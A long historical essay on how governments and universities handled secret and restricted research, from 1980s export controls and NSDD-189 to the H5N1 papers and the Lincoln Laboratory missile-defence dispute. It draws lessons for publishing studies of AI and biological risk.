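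In other fields officials turned to export controls, the licensing rules for sending weapons, some commercial goods and related technical data abroad. The State Department runs the rules for military items, and the Commerce Department runs those for goods with both civilian and military uses. Under these rules, sharing technical data with a foreign national can count as an export even in an American laboratory. In December 1980 the director of a Pentagon programme on very fast computer chips sent out a memo distinguishing basic research from work on device design, manufacturing equipment and software, which researchers would normally not be allowed to publish. The Commerce Department told at least one university to keep certain foreign scholars out of its sponsored research.

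The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested to the secretaries of commerce, state and defence in February 1981. Their letter is an appendix to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). They wrote that, under the new reading of the rules, professors in the affected fields could not lecture with foreign students in the room or publish in the open literature. They thought the only realistic way to contain the chip programme was to classify all of it, which would be self-defeating. They said most universities had concluded that classified research was incompatible with their purposes, and most of their scientists would rather change fields than work under such constraints. The research would then leave the universities, proceed "more slowly and less effectively", and lose its supply of new graduates.

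The presidents had an obvious interest in the outcome and offered no data to support their forecast. Most of the laboratories that universities gave up between 1967 and 1973 had carried on elsewhere, but they took their staff with them. The presidents were worried about professors who would stay on campus and study something else, and about students who would never enter the field. In a concession that people tend to forget, they also suggested that the Pentagon keep using its own classified facilities for the most sensitive parts of the chip programme. They thought this far preferable to controls on campus, even though universities would lose some of the work.

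### The Corson report

In 1982 the National Academies convened a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, at the request of the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. That January Admiral Bobby Inman, deputy director of the CIA, had given a speech on the conflict between science and security, which Corson credited with starting a widespread discussion. In August the Defense Department intervened at a conference in San Diego because four Russians were attending, and authors withdrew many of their papers. Gerald Lieberman, a Stanford vice provost, called the intervention "a prototype of just the thing we fear" in a press report, *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*.

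The Corson panel agreed with the government that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, and that some of these acquisitions damaged national security. It examined the serious losses closely and found no documented case that had resulted directly from open scientific communication. Equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade had done more harm. The panel's main concern about campuses was know-how, the practical skill of making something work. It thought people seldom pass on know-how effectively in print or in short conversations, and acquire it mostly by working for a long time beside someone who has it. This assumption matters for AI-bio findings because a laboratory uplift study tests whether a chatbot can supply some of that skill.

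The panel's general recommendation was "security by accomplishment", meaning that continuing to invent faster than its rivals would protect the country better than guarding its existing inventions. Open criticism catches errors, and prompt publication lets others build on a result. The panel also warned that restrictions would discourage university scientists from entering certain fields, a milder version of the presidents' forecast.

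The panel sorted university research into three groups. By far the largest needed no restriction. A small amount should be classified, and the panel left each university to decide whether to accept such work, noting that most would not. The third group was a "gray area" between these, for which the panel proposed limited written agreements. Research belonged there only if it met four criteria. The technology had to be developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or be dual-use and involve production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. And the United States had to be the only source, or the only other sources had to be friendly countries whose controls were as good.

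The panel proposed that, for a project in the grey area, a funding agency could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part, though not from entering the building. The agency could also see manuscripts when researchers submitted them to a journal, and would have 60 days to ask for changes. The university would keep the right to publish. The panel also wanted the government to keep a count of these restrictions.

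Research on monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made copies of a single antibody, was one of the panel's examples of a field that failed the test. It was moving quickly into use, but the panel saw no way it could produce a significant military advance. The panel wrote its criteria with the Soviet armed forces in mind. A study that found a weak safeguard in an AI model might be useless to a rival army and still help a small group of criminals, so the panel's third criterion would not cover it.

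### NSDD-189 and the missing middle

The Pentagon tried to create something like a grey area, with more power for itself than the panel had recommended. In September 1982 Richard DeLauer, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told the armed services to require a prepublication copy of every paper from new and renewed basic research contracts, according to Physics Today (1983). By 1984 the department had a three-level plan, described in The Harvard Crimson. Researchers whose work was not sensitive would send the department their papers when they submitted them to a journal. Those in sensitive areas of basic research would send them 60 days earlier, and the department could only give advice. In sensitive areas of "exploratory development", which is closer to application, the department wanted the right to change or withhold papers.

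The presidents of MIT, Stanford and Caltech wrote to the government that April to say that their institutions would refuse such work, and Harvard took the same position. DeLauer came to agree with them. Physics Today reported that he called the idea of restricting unclassified research "crazy" because nobody had defined "sensitive" and contract officers might apply the label too freely.

Refusal was easier for some universities than for others. In *U.S. Reverses Policy On Research Rules*, Menn reported in October 1985 that government contracts paid for about a fifth of Harvard's operating budget, or roughly $120 million a year, but that the Pentagon provided only a small part of that. Menn also reported that the presidents of 12 scientific associations, with a combined two million members, had pledged not to present papers at meetings restricted to US citizens.

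President Reagan's administration gave way in a directive, NSDD-189, dated 21 September 1985 and announced six days later. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), distinguishes fundamental research, whether basic or applied, from proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, "the mechanism for control" is classification. Each agency must decide before it makes an award whether to classify the work, and must review its awards periodically afterwards. No one may restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

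Scientists were pleased with the directive. The Physics Today editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called it a milestone, but warned that the real test would be how it worked in practice. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* was less confident, and argued that the directive and the memorandum sent with it to the Cabinet contained a loophole that could let the administration reassert control.

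NSDD-189 left out the Corson panel's middle category. Suppose a federal agency funds an uplift study and is alarmed by a draft. Under the panel's scheme, the agency could have had 60 days to persuade the authors to remove a paragraph, but the university would have made the final decision. Under NSDD-189, the agency must either classify the result or let the authors publish it. If the agency classifies it, a university that bans classified research has to give up the project, however small the dangerous part was. The ban therefore determines where the research can be done, although the university adopted it with different projects in mind.

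Universities had good reason to want a choice only between classifying research and leaving it unrestricted. An authorised official has to justify each decision to classify, so an agency is unlikely to do it because of a vague worry. Officials would probably use a milder control much more often because it would be easier to impose. But the same rule works badly for a finding that is dangerous only in part, because the official cannot insist on a small change and may classify the whole finding instead.

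### How practice weakened the choice

The exception for statutes allowed export controls. Federal rules exempt fundamental research at American universities from most licensing if the results will be published without restriction. Chan and colleagues explained that any formal or contractual limit on sharing results can remove the exemption. A university that agrees to let a sponsor withhold part of a paper may need a licence before a foreign student can work on the project. Space scientists were affected most, because the State Department's list covered scientific satellites and the exemption did not cover training foreigners to use listed equipment.

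Some agencies also kept using the word "sensitive". In November 2001 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, confirmed in a letter that NSDD-189 remained in force. But by the next year MIT was seeing contracts that required a review of results for "sensitive" information, a term nobody had defined, and it refused them all. Gray wrote in 2003 that MIT had turned down several federal grants and contracts that would have given access only to US citizens.

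In 2010 President Obama issued an executive order replacing the agencies' many improvised labels with a single system, controlled unclassified information. An agency now has to cite a law, regulation or government-wide policy that calls for protection. This improved on undefined labels, but it also gave the middle category that NSDD-189 had omitted a permanent place in federal contracts. The system is hard to reconcile with open publication, and the Pentagon had to remind its officials that year that they should not ordinarily restrict fundamental research. A university may therefore face a restricted project that its ban on classified research does not mention.

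### Biology after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and two senators, and five people died. Biologists had largely escaped the disputes of the 1980s, but within weeks of the attacks they were subject to a new criminal law, and their main federal sponsor had the power to classify information.

The USA Patriot Act of October 2001 prohibited "restricted persons" from possessing or shipping select agents, the dangerous microbes and toxins on a federal list. Restricted persons included certain foreign nationals, people who had been indicted or convicted of certain crimes, users of illegal drugs and people with a history of mental illness. In 2002 Congress also required laboratories to register and the government to screen everyone with access to the agents. These rules didn't make any results secret, but a professor who worked with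 the agents now had to exclude some students and colleagues because of their nationality or medical history, which open universities had refused to do for the Pentagon.

A presidential order of 10 December 2001, the White House's *Designation Under Executive Order 12958*, gave the secretary of health and human services the power to classify information as Secret. The department pays for most federally funded biomedical research through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so an official responsible for funding university biology could now decide that a result was a national secret. KFF Health News' *Bush Gives HHS Secretary Power to Classify Information as Secret* reported that a spokesman expected the department to classify only a "narrow subset" of documents, mostly on bioterrorism and preparedness. The heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture received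 the same power in 2002, according to the Federal Register.

In a review of its first decade with the power to classify information, HHS (2012) counted about 30 documents that it had originally classified, some of them drafts that it later destroyed. Six were inspector general's reports, which the review declassified. Most of the others were Food and Drug Administration assessments of how terrorists might attack the food supply. The department had one classification guide, which one expert used. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Originally and Derivatively Classified Documents Met Most Federal Requirements* (2013) examined the files as they stood in August 2012 and found 13 originally classified documents. It also found about 700 documents, mainly briefing slides, intelligence summaries and emails, that repeated classified information from elsewhere.

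The department's review describes no classified result from a university grant, and it ends by affirming the classification order's protection for basic research. Ten years of restraint is good evidence of how health officials think, but weaker evidence of how a security agency or a later secretary would treat the same findings.

The government did make some biological research secret, but in its own facilities. The Department of Homeland Security created the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick, the former home of the weapons programme, and hired a contractor to run it. Part of the centre's job is "threat characterisation", laboratory work on how dangerous agents might behave in an attacker's hands, which helps officials decide which vaccines and detectors to buy. Its results also help fill gaps in the government's bioterrorism risk assessment, which outside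 reviewers later criticised. The department classified much of this work, and critics repeated Matthew Meselson's 1970 objection that other countries would suspect a secret defensive programme of being offensive. Classified AI-bio research would fit easily into a centre of this kind, which already has cleared biologists, secure laboratories and an agency that wants the results.

### MIT's committee of 2002

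MIT had more experience than any other university with both open and classified research, since it kept its campus open and managed Lincoln Laboratory. After the attacks of 2001, its provost and the chair of its faculty asked five professors to decide whether the old policy still made sense. Sheila Widnall, who had been secretary of the Air Force in the 1990s, chaired the group. The other members included Jerome Friedman, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Harvey Sapolsky, who directed MIT's security studies programme. The group delivered its conclusions in June 2002.

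Since 1975 MIT's rules had allowed classified or otherwise restricted research on campus if the provost approved the project in advance. The 1990 wording limited approval to rare cases where the work was crucial to MIT's educational mission and demonstrably necessary for the national good. Otherwise MIT would decline the project and, if appropriate, "propose it for consideration off-campus or elsewhere". In 27 years no provost had approved such a project. A university's written policy can therefore make it look more permissive than it is in practice.

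The committee agreed that public service could justify secret work on campus, but said that nothing else could, including money, patriotism, career advancement and the progress of science. It accepted that allowing classified projects would draw more professors and students into national security research. It also warned that classified programmes "can often degrade in quality over time" without rigorous scrutiny by qualified outsiders, a point that defenders of bans often leave out. The committee thought MIT could supply that scrutiny by sending people to where the classified work was done.

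Its objections to bringing classified work to campus were mostly practical. Laboratories and computer systems would have to be closed off, separating colleagues who could enter from those who could not. Department heads would need clearances to judge the work of their own staff. Students doing unclassified research near a classified project would face a higher risk of the government classifying their theses, either midway or on completion. A paper containing no classified information might still need government review because one of its authors also did classified work.

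The committee described cases in which the government had classified the results of open research after the fact because it considered them so important. This often took the work out of the professor's hands and affected students' theses and publications. The committee called such cases extraordinary. It also worried that contract officers would start watching projects in the hope of classifying results as they emerged.

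The committee recommended that nobody do classified research on campus, that no student need a security clearance for a thesis, and that no thesis topic require access to classified material. If a security review led the government to classify any part of a thesis, the committee said, MIT should treat that area as unsuitable for later students. It also recommended that MIT not store classified documents on campus, so that the university could say "unequivocally" that it had none there.

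The rules were much looser for professors. The committee estimated that as many as 75 faculty members held clearances, nearly all through outside bodies such as the Energy Department and the Air Force. A clearance could take 18 months to obtain, so a professor without one could not respond quickly to a request for help. The committee wanted MIT to hold clearances for faculty who needed them and to arrange places at Lincoln Laboratory or Draper where they could read and use secret material. Professors would have to tell their department heads and the provost when they started such work. In a national emergency, the provost could open specialised campus facilities to restricted work for a short, fixed period. The committee's example was forensic analysis of biological material, which investigators of the anthrax letters had needed months before.

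A cleared MIT professor could thus have checked a secret study of AI and biological risk, but could not have taken it back to campus, had students help or let colleagues read the result. The arrangement also depended on Lincoln or Draper, and most universities have no such laboratory nearby. At Lincoln, the government had to approve anything that staff released, classified or not, and the committee warned that a professor who collaborated there might have to submit unrelated papers for review.

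MIT's rules for corporate sponsors were nearly as strict. Sponsors could not approve or alter published results. They could delay publication for up to 90 days, or 120 with an extension, to file patents or remove confidential information included by mistake. MIT would not accept projects that required students to see company secrets, and would not let students sign nondisclosure agreements as part of a project. An AI developer that wanted to share an unprotected model or its usage records with a research group would have faced these limits whether or not the government was involved.

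The committee expected biology to test its framework next. It could easily imagine a laboratory like Lincoln doing classified biological research in the Boston area, and believed the framework would apply. A little over a year later the government did choose Boston for one of two national biodefence laboratories built to handle the most dangerous pathogens, but gave it to Boston University. Many residents of the South End, where the university planned to build, opposed the laboratory and feared secret weapons research. University officials promised that it would do no classified work. Such a promise covers the contracts a university signs, but not results that the government classifies later.

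University of Pennsylvania administrators had considered reopening the question of classified research, but in 2003 the university decided to keep its policy against it. The student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, approved of the decision in *The right call on research policy*, citing the Patriot Act's exclusions by nationality and medical history. The editors noted that the university's report had not settled whether to build an off-campus facility, and they advised against building one.

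### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely passed from one person to another but had by then infected almost 600 people known to the World Health Organization (WHO) and killed more than half of them. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had both asked whether the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals, and both found in ferrets that it could. Fouchier's paper went to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. NIH had helped to fund both studies.

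The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the manuscripts. This panel of outside experts, set up in 2004, advises federal agencies on biological research that others could misuse. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work to do harm. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the details would get them another way. The government passed the request on to the authors and editors but, like the board, could only advise them. The editor of *Science* said his decision would depend on a workable plan for giving the missing parts to responsible scientists who asked.

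The board was proposing what is now called managed access. Earlier committees had already described two weaknesses in this compromise. The Corson panel had argued that the most important fact about a new technology is usually that it exists, because once one country has shown that something can be done, others will confidently try. The board's plan would have announced that fact to everyone. MIT's committee had written that results published without their methods "do not in fact constitute science", since nobody can repeat or refute them. But a reader who knows only that something is possible still has a great deal of work to do, and the board thought the delay was worth having.

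Under NSDD-189, the proper way to restrict this research was to classify it. The health secretary had held that power for ten years, but there were several reasons not to use it. Fouchier's team worked in a Dutch hospital with Dutch staff, and the United States had no practical way to make them keep an American secret. The manuscripts had already gone to editors and reviewers, and Fouchier had described his main finding at a conference in Malta that September. Classification would also have kept the details from the people who could best use them, flu scientists and health officials in the Asian countries where the virus was circulating, because almost none of them could have obtained an American clearance. The legal case for classifying Kawaoka's paper was stronger, since an American university had done the work with federal money, but doing so would have achieved little while a similar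 paper came out of Rotterdam.

The government tried to set up a restricted route for sharing the papers' details, but failed. Officials could not quickly find a lawful way to decide who worldwide should receive the details and to stop those people from passing them on. Export rules made this harder because the exemption for fundamental research depends on unrestricted publication, so sharing details that the researchers had agreed to withhold might have required a licence for each foreign recipient. In February 2012 the WHO brought together 22 people, mostly flu experts, including the lead scientist of each paper. They concluded that a restricted system would be too difficult to create in time and recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause this kind of experiment.

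The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers, with clarified data, and heard a classified briefing on the risks. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after further revision. One of the six, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. Outsiders could compare his complaint with the board's public explanation, but they had no access to the briefing.

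The Dutch government then held up Fouchier's paper under European Union rules on dual-use goods. It decided that sending the revised manuscript to *Science* was an export of controlled technology and that he needed a licence. The rules exempt basic scientific research, but officials did not accept that his work qualified. Fouchier threatened to submit the paper without permission, then applied under protest and received the licence in late April. A Dutch court agreed in 2013 that he had needed a licence, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed one. The Netherlands had required official permission to publish a university result that nobody had classified, and a refusal could have blocked publication.

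*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full, in large part because there was no working alternative to full publication. Scientists and officials had failed to devise one in six months, even though the whole field had paused its work and the two papers concerned only a handful of methods. AI-bio findings come from many more groups.

On 29 March 2012, as the NSABB was meeting, the government issued a policy for federally funded research on 15 agents and toxins that others could misuse. Agencies had to review their projects and reduce the risks, for example by changing the design of an experiment. If that was not enough, an agency could ask the researchers to voluntarily leave details out of a paper, classify the research in line with NSDD-189, or end the funding. It might also refer classified research to another department for funding.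 A team at a university that bans classified research would have lost the project whether the agency classified it or stopped funding it.

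## When outsiders checked secret claims, 1985 to 2011

Once research has moved to a laboratory that accepts secret work, scientists elsewhere can check it only if the government lets them see it. In 1985 the government let a group of physicists examine its plans for laser weapons. In 2003 it refused to show investigators chosen by MIT the secret documents they needed to examine a complaint about MIT's own laboratory.

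### Physicists and laser weapons, 1983 to 1987

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles useless. Supporters of the programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", expected a great deal from directed-energy weapons, which would use powerful lasers and beams of atomic particles to destroy missiles in flight. Physicists disagreed about whether these weapons could work, and some of the evidence was secret. That November the American Physical Society, the country's largest organisation of physicists, authorised its own study, hoping the government would share classified information.

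Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon official who later dropped his plan to restrict unclassified research, endorsed the study within weeks. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (1987) quotes him as saying that an impartial report could help in "coalescing scientific opinion" behind the president's aims. The Pentagon probably opened its files partly because it expected a favorable report.

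The society chose the 15 members. Eight worked at universities, and five came from military institutions or laboratories that did defence work, including Lincoln Laboratory. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories led the group. The president's science adviser offered to look for federal money, but the society used its own funds and $200,000 from each of two private foundations. Harvard had long refused secret contracts, but this study did not require one because the members received briefings as the society's experts.

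The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran the programme, gave the group classified technical briefings, and government laboratories and contractors also helped. Cohen's *Classified SDI Report Revised for Publication* says that the physicists agreed in return to let officials review their report before publication, and describes them as the first independent scientists to see the programme's secret documents. The society had asked for an unclassified report from the start, so the group knew that it would have to defend its conclusions to readers without clearances. In its grant proposal, the group also ruled out evaluating the small nuclear explosions that were supposed to power X-ray lasers, because that subject was "inherently classified".

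The American Physical Society's *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (1987) concluded that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. One type of chemical laser needed to be 100,000 times more powerful. The group did not claim that such weapons were impossible, but it estimated that even in the best circumstances it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" to learn enough to judge whether they would be effective and could survive an attack.

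### Seven months of security review

The physicists sent the programme office what they considered an unclassified report on 25 September 1986. In December the office told them it considered roughly half of the 800 typed pages classified. Just before Christmas the two sides went through the text paragraph by paragraph, and the physicists then rewrote the disputed parts, often replacing them with their own calculations or with references to published papers. At the end of January an official announced that the report would probably appear within a couple of weeks. Instead it went to lawyers and classification officers at the State Department, the Energy Department, the three armed services and the office of the secretary of defence.

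On 21 March 1987 Patel received a version with cuts that the group and the society's review committee thought damaged the report's integrity. They refused it, and after negotiations the government restored some of the missing material. The government cleared the report on 10 April, six and a half months after submission, and the society released it on 23 April.

George Pake, the Xerox executive who chaired the review committee, told the society in a letter that the cuts were "small but significant" (extracts in American Physical Society, 1987). He said that the only serious loss was a detailed discussion of some of the ways an attacker could defeat the defences, and that no existing secret information would overturn the report's basic conclusions. Readers without a clearance could not check this assurance, but it carried some weight because his committee included both people who had worked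 on weapons for decades and people who doubted the programme. Pake also said that the group had not judged how well the government was running its research, because too much of the programme was classified for it to realistically do so.

### What the programme's defenders replied

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization collected the criticisms in a dossier, *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987). It praised the technical chapters as an objective appraisal and planned to use them as a benchmark for its own progress, but called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It also complained that the report was out of date, and listed advances made since the group wrote it. The complaint was fair, but the organization's own review had caused much of the delay.

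Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who chaired the programme's science advisory committee, was much harsher. He told Republican members of Congress that the report contained errors of up to a hundredfold, all of which made defence look harder than it was, and he compared the society's publishing standards with the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis. Petras Avizonis, an Air Force scientist who had served on the study group, was milder, telling an Albuquerque newspaper that the ten-year estimate was an overgeneralisation because some technologies were much closer to maturity than others.

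The most useful criticism came from Lowell Wood and Gregory Canavan, physicists at the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories. They noticed that the report's summary gave the best power of one kind of chemical laser as somewhat above 200 kilowatts, while a later chapter gave more than a megawatt. The study's chairmen admitted the mistake in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) and reduced the necessary improvement from a factor of 100 to 20. They blamed the programme office, whose classification requirements had changed during the review. The office replied that it had commented only on classification, and that editing was the society's job.

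Other disagreements came from different assumptions. Canavan thought that a free-electron laser, which draws its light from a beam of fast electrons, would need about 4 megawatts, while the study's estimate was at least 1,000. The chairmen explained that their figure was for a single laser on the ground, with mirrors in space directing its beam, whereas Canavan had compared it with lasers in orbit at much shorter range. A physicist with no clearance could follow both arguments and decide which design was more realistic.

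It is harder to show that the study changed the programme. While the physicists were working, the office shifted its short-term plans towards kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it. The study had not examined these. Holmes, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* that it was therefore of little use in judging whether the country could deploy defences in the 1990s. The society's governing council also made the report easier to dismiss. On 24 April, one day after the release, it urged the government not to commit early to deploying any part of the system, a recommendation that went well beyond what the group had studied. Seitz used the statement as evidence that the society was acting politically.

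### The missile test and Lincoln Laboratory

MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory in 1970, so it was still responsible for the conduct of the laboratory's scientists thirty years later, when a professor on its open campus challenged their secret work.

The dispute began with a flight test on 24 June 1997, when a rocket carried an infrared sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and nine decoys. Boeing ran the test, and the contractor TRW used the data to try out software meant to tell the warhead from the decoys. TRW had fired Nira Schwartz, an engineer, in March 1996 after she reported that one part of the software did not work. She sued on the government's behalf under a law that rewards people who expose fraud by contractors, and later added claims about the test.

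The Justice Department had to decide whether to join the lawsuit, so the missile defence office asked a standing advisory group to assess the software. Five scientists from federally funded research centres, two of them from Lincoln Laboratory, did the work. Their secret report, delivered in January 1999, found that the basic software was well designed and worked properly but needed refinement. In March the department decided not to join.

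Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of missile defence, wrote to the White House in May 2000. In the letter, which CBS News quoted, he claimed that the simplest balloon decoys would defeat the system and that officials and contractors had tampered with the data to hide this. He later called the Lincoln scientists' review fraudulent as well, though he had access only to a late draft. A Pentagon investigator had blacked out the parts he thought secret and sent the draft to Schwartz, and a copy had reached Postol.

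The government responded by classifying what Postol had written. Three security agents visited his office without an appointment, which he described as an attempt to intimidate him. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, examined the episode in *DOD Security Classification* (2001) and found that the Pentagon had followed the classification order. The FBI agreed that the letter contained secret information but accepted that Postol had believed it was unclassified. The Pentagon's missile defence agency then classified the blacked-out draft too, although it was widely available on the internet, and security agents asked MIT to collect the copies. MIT's president and provost thought the request was unreasonable and negotiated a compromise.

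### Why MIT could not investigate

In May 2001 Postol asked MIT's president to investigate. The main account of what followed is *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006), written by a faculty committee that MIT asked to explain the delay. The official who would normally have handled the complaint was a Canadian citizen and could not get a clearance, so the provost, Robert Brown, had to handle it himself. He needed a willing professor with a clearance and the right expertise. After more than one attempt he found Edward Crawley, an aeronautics professor, who began a preliminary inquiry in March 2002.

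Crawley could read the secret report, and in his first draft he found no reason to investigate further. After Postol responded at length, Crawley changed his recommendation. He did not find misconduct, but he listed six questions that he could not resolve and thought required a full investigation. They included why the Lincoln scientists had not mentioned that the sensor had run too warm, and why they had analysed only part of the flight data.

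MIT planned to hire outside investigators who already held clearances, but in May 2003 the missile defence agency refused them access to the documents. The rules required that they need the documents for work "essential" to a classified contract, and the agency decided that they did not. MIT's managers could usually make this judgement for Lincoln Laboratory, but the Pentagon could overrule them. The government had already persuaded a court to dismiss Schwartz's lawsuits by invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence on national security grounds. It argued that it could not show MIT's investigators what it had refused to show a judge. The agency then classified Crawley's report and told MIT to collect every copy.

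The agency also told MIT that the FBI and the GAO had already ruled out fraud. MIT replied that neither had addressed Crawley's six questions, and it was right about the GAO, which had said it could not vouch for the accuracy of the secret review. The deadlock lasted 33 months. Canizares and colleagues blamed it mainly on the government's claim of state secrets in a related lawsuit, and not on classification alone. That explanation is persuasive for this case, since MIT had settled a few earlier complaints at Lincoln, none of which had needed classified documents. But the government could not have made the claim if the documents had been open, and a university cannot predict when someone will file a related lawsuit.

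### How the dispute ended

In late 2005 the Pentagon agreed to investigate the matter itself. It appointed Brendan Godfrey, who directed the Air Force's office for basic research. At MIT's insistence it also appointed an outside adviser, Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin who had served on MIT's governing board. Augustine disclosed past ties to several of the organisations involved. The two had full access to the documents and interviewed nearly 50 people over nine months.

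Godfrey (2007), in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, cleared the two scientists but agreed with part of the criticism. A fault had kept the sensor from cooling to its normal temperature, and he thought the scientists should have discussed this. They replied that their report was meant for about ten people, that those involved in the test knew about the fault, and that the data were adequate anyway. Godfrey accepted these points and decided that the omission was not misconduct. The scientists had also analysed only 17 seconds of data when about seven more were usable. In the extra seconds the software still identified the mock warhead, although the probability it gave to one decoy rose considerably towards the end.

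Postol was wrong on another point, and secrecy had helped to mislead him. He had argued that the scientists could not have found a regular oscillation in the signals because the charts he had seen did not show one. A review of the original sensor data found the oscillation, which was hard to see in the charts. The FBI had earlier blamed some of his objections on important scientific information missing from the blacked-out draft. Outsiders who work from a censored document can make errors that its authors could quickly correct but may be legally barred from explaining.

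Godfrey also found the government's claims about the software's success "overly broad" and not fully supported by the data, and he faulted the Pentagon for failing to investigate within a reasonable time. His verdict on the scientists covered only research misconduct, which federal rules define as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, not honest error, so a poor technical review could pass. The GAO had pointed out in 2002 that the five reviewers never processed the raw data themselves, and so could neither prove nor disprove TRW's claim. Abel (2002) went further in the Boston Globe article *Finding Flaws in Missile Defense*, describing the Lincoln-led review as flawed and the test's success as exaggerated.

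MIT accepted Godfrey's findings. MIT News' *Department of Defense report finds no basis for research misconduct charges* quoted the new provost, Rafael Reif, on the toll that the long process had taken on the two scientists and their families. Brown had defended the laboratory earlier, saying in an MIT statement that he knew of no federal report that accused its staff of withholding information from investigators. But an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2008), used documents released under freedom of information law to argue that MIT had hidden signs of possible fraud from Congress. The Tech (2007) had already reported that the dispute raised doubts about how MIT could oversee classified research that it could not investigate independently.

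The Pentagon had the final say on access, regardless of who managed the laboratory. But when it opened its own investigation, it accepted that examining a misconduct complaint was essential work under the contract. Canizares and colleagues thought MIT should cite this as a precedent if the problem came up again.

### The bioterrorism risk assessment

The Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment is closer in subject to AI-biosecurity findings. The department completed its first assessment in 2006 to estimate which biological agents posed the greatest risk, and did not make it public. It asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method. A council committee published its review in 2008 as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*.

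The committee found that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the available data could support. It also objected that the department had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices instead of treating terrorists as intelligent opponents who respond to defences. It advised the department to correct these faults before basing decisions on the assessment.

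Outsiders could follow these objections because they concerned the method and not the secret numbers. But outsiders could not judge how much the mistakes had changed the ranking of agents. The department later produced new versions and kept those from the public too, so few people outside government could check whether it had fixed the problems.

### When cleared review worked

The table compares the four main reviews in the two missile defence cases.

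| Review | Who chose the reviewers | What they could see | What the public could read | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics study, 1985–87 | The American Physical Society | Classified briefings and documents | More than 400 pages, with small cuts | Public debate and a corrected figure; no clear effect on the programme |
| Review of TRW's software, 1998–99 | The advisory group's director, with staff from federal research centres | The software and the contractor's processed data | Nothing officially; a censored draft leaked | The Justice Department stayed out of the lawsuit |
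| MIT's inquiry, 2002 | MIT's provost | The secret review and related documents | Nothing at first, because the government classified the report | A request for a full investigation, which the Pentagon blocked |
| Godfrey's investigation, 2006–07 | The Pentagon, with an adviser MIT had asked for | Everything the investigator requested | A full public report | The scientists cleared; the Pentagon criticised for delay |

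Independence from the agency helped most when the reviewers also had bargaining power. The physicists could reject the censored version of March 1987 because they had their own money and, as famous scientists, could have embarrassed the Pentagon by announcing that it was suppressing their report. Crawley was also independent, but he could not stop the government from classifying his report. The officials who wanted the software review got a report that only about ten people were supposed to read, and nobody else could ask about the sensor until a draft leaked.

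Access also has to last as long as the review. The physicists agreed their terms with the programme office before they started and kept their access to the end. MIT lost its access partway through, after Crawley's questions had become inconvenient. The rules let MIT appoint investigators but did not guarantee them access. A university that sends professors to check a classified study would need a written promise of access that covers complaints and follow-up investigations as well as the first reading.

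A single panel can make mistakes even when its members are excellent. Wood and Canavan found the laser error because they knew the field, had access to secret work of their own and strongly disagreed with the panel. They could publish their objections, and the chairmen had to answer them. The public would have learned much less if the programme's defenders had been able to reply only in secret, or if every cleared expert had served on the same panel.

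The physicists had an advantage that reviewers of AI-bio findings may lack. Much of their argument rested on the physics of light and matter, so when officials objected to a secret passage, the physicists could often make the same point from published sources. Nobody can derive the result of a secret uplift study this way. If an agency classified the finding that novices with an AI model did twice as well as novices without one, a cleared panel could check the data and confirm the conclusion, but outsiders would have to trust the panel, as they trusted Pake's assurance about the secret evidence.

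These cases are too few to show which condition mattered most. The physics study had private money, agreed access, eminent members and a public report, and any one of these might have been enough alone or useless without the others. All the cases are American, and they are known because they produced public reports or quarrels. Reviews in which cleared scientists quietly corrected an error, or in which an agency turned outsiders away at the start, would leave much less evidence. None of the reviews settled whether the weapons would have worked or how large the risk of bioterrorism was.

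These cases show how slow such reviews can be. The physics study took 21 months from its start to publication, and Godfrey finished more than five and a half years after Postol's complaint to MIT. At that pace, a panel that had to find members, obtain clearances and negotiate access for each new study of an AI model would usually report after most people had stopped using the model.

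## What open studies of AI and biological risk have found, 2023 to 2026

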